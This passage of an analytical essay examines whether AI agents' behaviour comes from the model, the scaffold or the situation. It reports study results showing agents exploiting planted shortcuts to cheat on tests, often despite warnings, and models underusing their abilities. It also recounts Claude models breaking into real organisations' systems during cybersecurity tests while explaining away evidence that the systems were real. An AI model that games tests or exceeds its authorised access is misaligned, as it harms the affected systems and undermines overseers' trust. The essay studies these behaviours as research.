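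Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks, probably because it doesn't let the model continue when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A programmer could not have used either result to predict how OpenCode would do with the other model.

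It is surprising that mini-SWE-agent keeps up, because it gives the model only a command line and never shortens the history, much like the minimal scaffold that did so badly for Zhang, Xu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Liu and Han allowed agents far more steps, which makes a wasteful scaffold less harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every agent after 50 steps, and some agents in their minimal scaffold had a plausible repair when they ran out. On the hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent took about 141 steps with one of the DeepSeek models.

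### Is the scaffold part of the agent?

Someone could object that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial, because nobody uses a model without one. On this view, the agent is the two together, and asking which of them caused its success is a category mistake. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as a description of agents in use. A company choosing a coding agent needs to know whether it repairs the software, and a gain from better error messages is as useful to the company as a gain from better training. But they reply that people also use agents' scores to rank models, and a ranking misleads if each model ran in a different scaffold.

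The reply is right, and the separation matters for prediction as well as for rankings. The same model may run in thousands of scaffolds, many of which its developer has never seen. To predict what it will do in a new one, we need to know which abilities it keeps when the scaffold changes. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that to learn how a model will perform in ordinary use, testers should run it in the scaffold people will use, and to learn the most it can do, they should try several and take the best result.

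The objection is stronger when developers train a model inside one scaffold, because the model's weights then come to depend on that scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. A low score in an unfamiliar scaffold would then partly reflect the change of scaffold, and testers could not treat any one scaffold as neutral.

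### Will stronger models need less scaffolding?

The newest results suggest that the strongest models depend little on the details of a scaffold, at least for repairing software. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, did almost as well in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, and also in a year-old version of Claude Code. But when a model already solves most of the tasks, a better scaffold can't add much, so the differences between scaffolds might reappear on harder tasks.

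Among the ten models in *Harness-Bench*, stronger models varied less from one scaffold to another when 80 per cent of the credit counted as success, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation. When only full marks counted, the correlation was 0.16, which is close to no relationship in a sample of ten models.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important. They argue that no improvement in the model can make up for a scaffold that gives it no feedback. Some program does have to run the model's commands and return the results, but it needn't be elaborate, because a capable model with a command line can keep its own notes in files and run its own checks. Gundlach and colleagues say future models may build the tools they need as they go, but think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more so.

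AI systems have begun to improve scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe a method called Agentic Harness Engineering, which automatically rewrote the scaffold around GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on a test of command-line work from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. The improvements also carried over to models from other developers. Such a scaffold resembles the trails on Hutchins's beach, because a weaker model can benefit from improvements it could not have made itself.

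## Do an AI agent's apparent goals belong to the model or to its situation?

Simon's ant has its own goal, which is to get home. The beach explains the bends in its path, but the ant would head for home on any beach. Most AI agents instead take a new goal from each prompt, so when one appears to want something, we have to ask where that goal came from.

When a programmer asks an agent to make some software pass its tests, the prompt supplies the goal. If the agent discovers that it can edit the tests, the situation suggests a different goal, which is to make the tests pass without fixing the software. An agent that exploits such shortcuts in task after task, even when its instructions forbid them, has a disposition that it carries between situations, as the ant carries its sense of where home is. A single run seldom shows whether an agent has such a disposition.

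### How much does a goal explain?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their example is a mouse that may be seeking cheese. They model the mouse as pursuing the cheese with some degree of competence and otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. They then find the degree of competence that best fits the mouse's choices, and compare the model's accuracy in predicting those choices with that of pure chance.

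If the mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, its score in bits is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.53 bits, one that always does so scores 1, and one that does so half the time scores 0. If walls leave only one open path, and it leads to the cheese, the mouse gets the cheese every time but scores 0. The walls already determine its path, as the beach shapes the ant's in Simon's parable, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese doesn't help predict where it goes.

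The score also falls when a goal becomes easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by widening the target from one square to as many as four. The best possible behaviour then scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if only those squares were its goal.

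Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and someone has to decide which goal to test. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that pursuit looks the same as wandering.

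An experimenter can often settle the first kind of doubt by swapping the cheese for another food or feeding the mouse beforehand. There will always be further distinctions to test, but only some matter for predicting what the mouse will do. In the black-hole case, a score of 0 is reasonable if we treat it as a lack of evidence for the goal, which MacDermott and colleagues warn is different from evidence that the goal is missing.

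Behaviour also doesn't show what is happening inside an agent. Two different ants can leave the same track, and a mouse that plans its route gets the same score as one that follows its nose if they make the same choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines changes to the environment with an examination of the model's internal activity. The agent in that study coped with changes that didn't make the task harder, but irrelevant goal-like cues could influence it. Finding information about a goal inside a model would show that the model represents the goal, but not that it acts on it.

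### Is the model trying?

A mouse may fail to reach cheese because it is clumsy or because it doesn't want the cheese. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate ability from effort by testing how fully models use the abilities they have. They gave eight models simple tasks with toy blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10 per cent.

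They first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job. From this they simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. The model's score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.5, and full effort would give an average of 17, the model scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

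Most models fell short, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. The other three tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random errors and distractions, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness belongs to the model. This is some evidence of a disposition, but the tasks share a setting and several subtasks, so we would expect the rankings to agree a fair amount.

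Prompts made a modest difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, but even with encouragement it didn't come close to using its full abilities, possibly because developers also train models to be brief and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be following that training at the expense of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued assigned goals, without scaffolds.

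### Optional shortcuts

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three kinds of machine-learning task to see what agents do when a situation offers an easier way to score well. An agent had to write a program that made predictions from a table of data, and could check the program's score on a public test. In one task, the rows came in groups, like repeated readings from the same device, and each group had its own hidden adjustment to the right answer. The same groups appeared in the training data and the public test, so a program could look up the adjustment, but this failed on a hidden test with new groups. Another task had near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In the third, the answers were coin flips, so a program that didn't cheat would average 50 per cent.

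Two language models judged whether each submitted program exploited its shortcut. Across seven agents, they classified 57.1 per cent of runs as cheating. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Repeated groups | 82.5% |
| Near-copies | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | 16.3% |

The low rate for coin flips is partly due to the judging rules. Agents often read the forbidden test answers while experimenting, but the judges didn't count this unless the final program used them.

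The model also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 76.1 per cent of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 50.0 per cent and Kimi K2.5 in 20.8 per cent. Kimi's figure understates how readily it cheated, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. It cheated in 46.8 per cent of the runs that recorded some.

Some of this may not deserve to be called cheating. In half the runs, the instructions asked for the best score and did not warn against using repeated groups, so an agent that used them was arguably pursuing the goal it had been given. The other half give better evidence of a disposition, because the prompt warned against such shortcuts. The cheating rate in those runs was still 54.0 per cent, about six points lower than without the warning. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. In most of the runs that both judges classified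 as cheating, the agent also showed some awareness of the shortcut, either by presenting it as a successful strategy or by questioning whether it was valid.

Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the scaffold was responsible. They switched GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Code to OpenCode. GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose by 4.7 points and Sonnet's fell by 4.2, but the confidence intervals for both changes included zero.

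This rules out a very large effect for these scaffolds, but not a moderate one. The comparison used 112 matched runs for GPT-5.4 and 97 for Sonnet. By a rough calculation, samples of that size leave an uncertainty of about ten points either way, so the results are consistent with a scaffold that raised GPT-5.4's rate by ten points. The warning's six-point effect was detectable because it was measured over more than 1,200 runs. The changes in opposite directions could also both be real, if OpenCode makes shortcuts more likely in one model and less likely in the other. All three scaffolds are general coding tools, and a scaffold that checked each program for leaked data might make much more difference.

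### When a test reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts gave the models a fictional target to attack and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Both the goal and the opportunity therefore came from the test setup. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

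In July, the company had described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had decided this was too generous. It now also faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm.

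The investigators reached this view partly by changing the situation while keeping the same model, the equivalent of moving the pebbles on the ant's beach. They altered the evidence and replayed parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It gave up its original plan only when the evidence was explicit. The model could recognise the signs, though. When the investigators showed fresh copies of it individual pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1 per cent of the time during the incident.

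The copies differed from the original only in their situation, because they had no long record of earlier steps in front of them. Another experiment suggests that this record strongly influenced the model. A reminder to stay within the assigned task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Another model, an internal research system, always abandoned its task soon after its intended target shut down if its instructions let it stop without penalty, which the original instructions did not.

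Anthropic also put different models in the same simulated copy of the incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The situation can't explain that difference, so the models must have had different dispositions. How the newer models would behave in a real incident is less clear, because they acted harmfully only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

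The investigators found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task. The models contributed a readiness to press on and to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

### Where does the agency lie?

If the prompt, the surroundings and the model all shape what happens, it isn't obvious which of them we should call the agent. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, place agency in the whole system. They say a system has agency to the extent that it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They argue that models, tools and people can do this better together than any of them can alone. When one model divides up a task and passes part of it to another,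 the second model receives a goal that no person wrote. The longer the chain of models, the less the original instruction constrains the goals at the end of it.

The best reply is that a system's behaviour can depend on one replaceable part. In Anthropic's simulated incident, changing the model while keeping the surroundings the same cut the rate of harmful action by more than half. Someone who attributed the harm only to the system would not know which part to change. Miehling and colleagues could accept this, since they want researchers to study interactions as well as models. But they mostly describe how agency could emerge from simpler parts, and do not test whether it has.

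*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that where agency lies depends on the observer's frame of reference, so no single location is correct. Under the definition it uses, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. The paper argues that an observer must make a choice before deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions. For example, we can treat a person holding a stick as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick, as the physicist Niels Bohr pointed out. We have similar freedom in assigning goals, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Whether a scaffold's notes belong to the agent would then depend on the frame we choose.

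But some frames are much more useful than others, depending on what we want to predict. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose a frame by its predictive power. Many findings stay the same whichever frame we choose. Two people who disagree about where the agent ends can still agree that replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 made harmful actions less common.

A more sceptical view is that language models are not agents, at least not in the way a bacterium is. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, point out that a bacterium continually rebuilds itself. Because it can die, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it moves itself towards the sugar. A language model does not maintain itself, has nothing at stake and responds only when prompted. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to know what he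 is doing. They accept that computational theories of mind would count such models as agents. They also accept that added memory and tools let a model direct more of its own activity, but they deny that these additions give it goals of its own.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a profile of capacities, such as representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. A sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have a little agency. People still set most of the final goals of today's AI agents, but the agents form their own plans and subgoals, much as a taxi driver chooses the route to a passenger's destination.

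This reply is strong if we want to predict behaviour, because a model can do harm while pursuing someone else's goal without having a stake in its own survival. Models are also not quite as passive as Barandiaran and Almendros suggest when they write that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it. In one of the incidents, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped attacking it without any human intervention. This may have been luck, since the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

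Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, object on different grounds to the search for agency inside models. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social settings, not a quantity that a model can have more or less of. They worry that companies will call their products agents to shift blame for what the products do. Attributions do vary, but the difference between an 80 per cent and a 30 per cent rate of harmful action does not depend on what anyone calls the model. Tracing a disposition to the model also doesn't excuse its developer, who trained it and decided where to run it.
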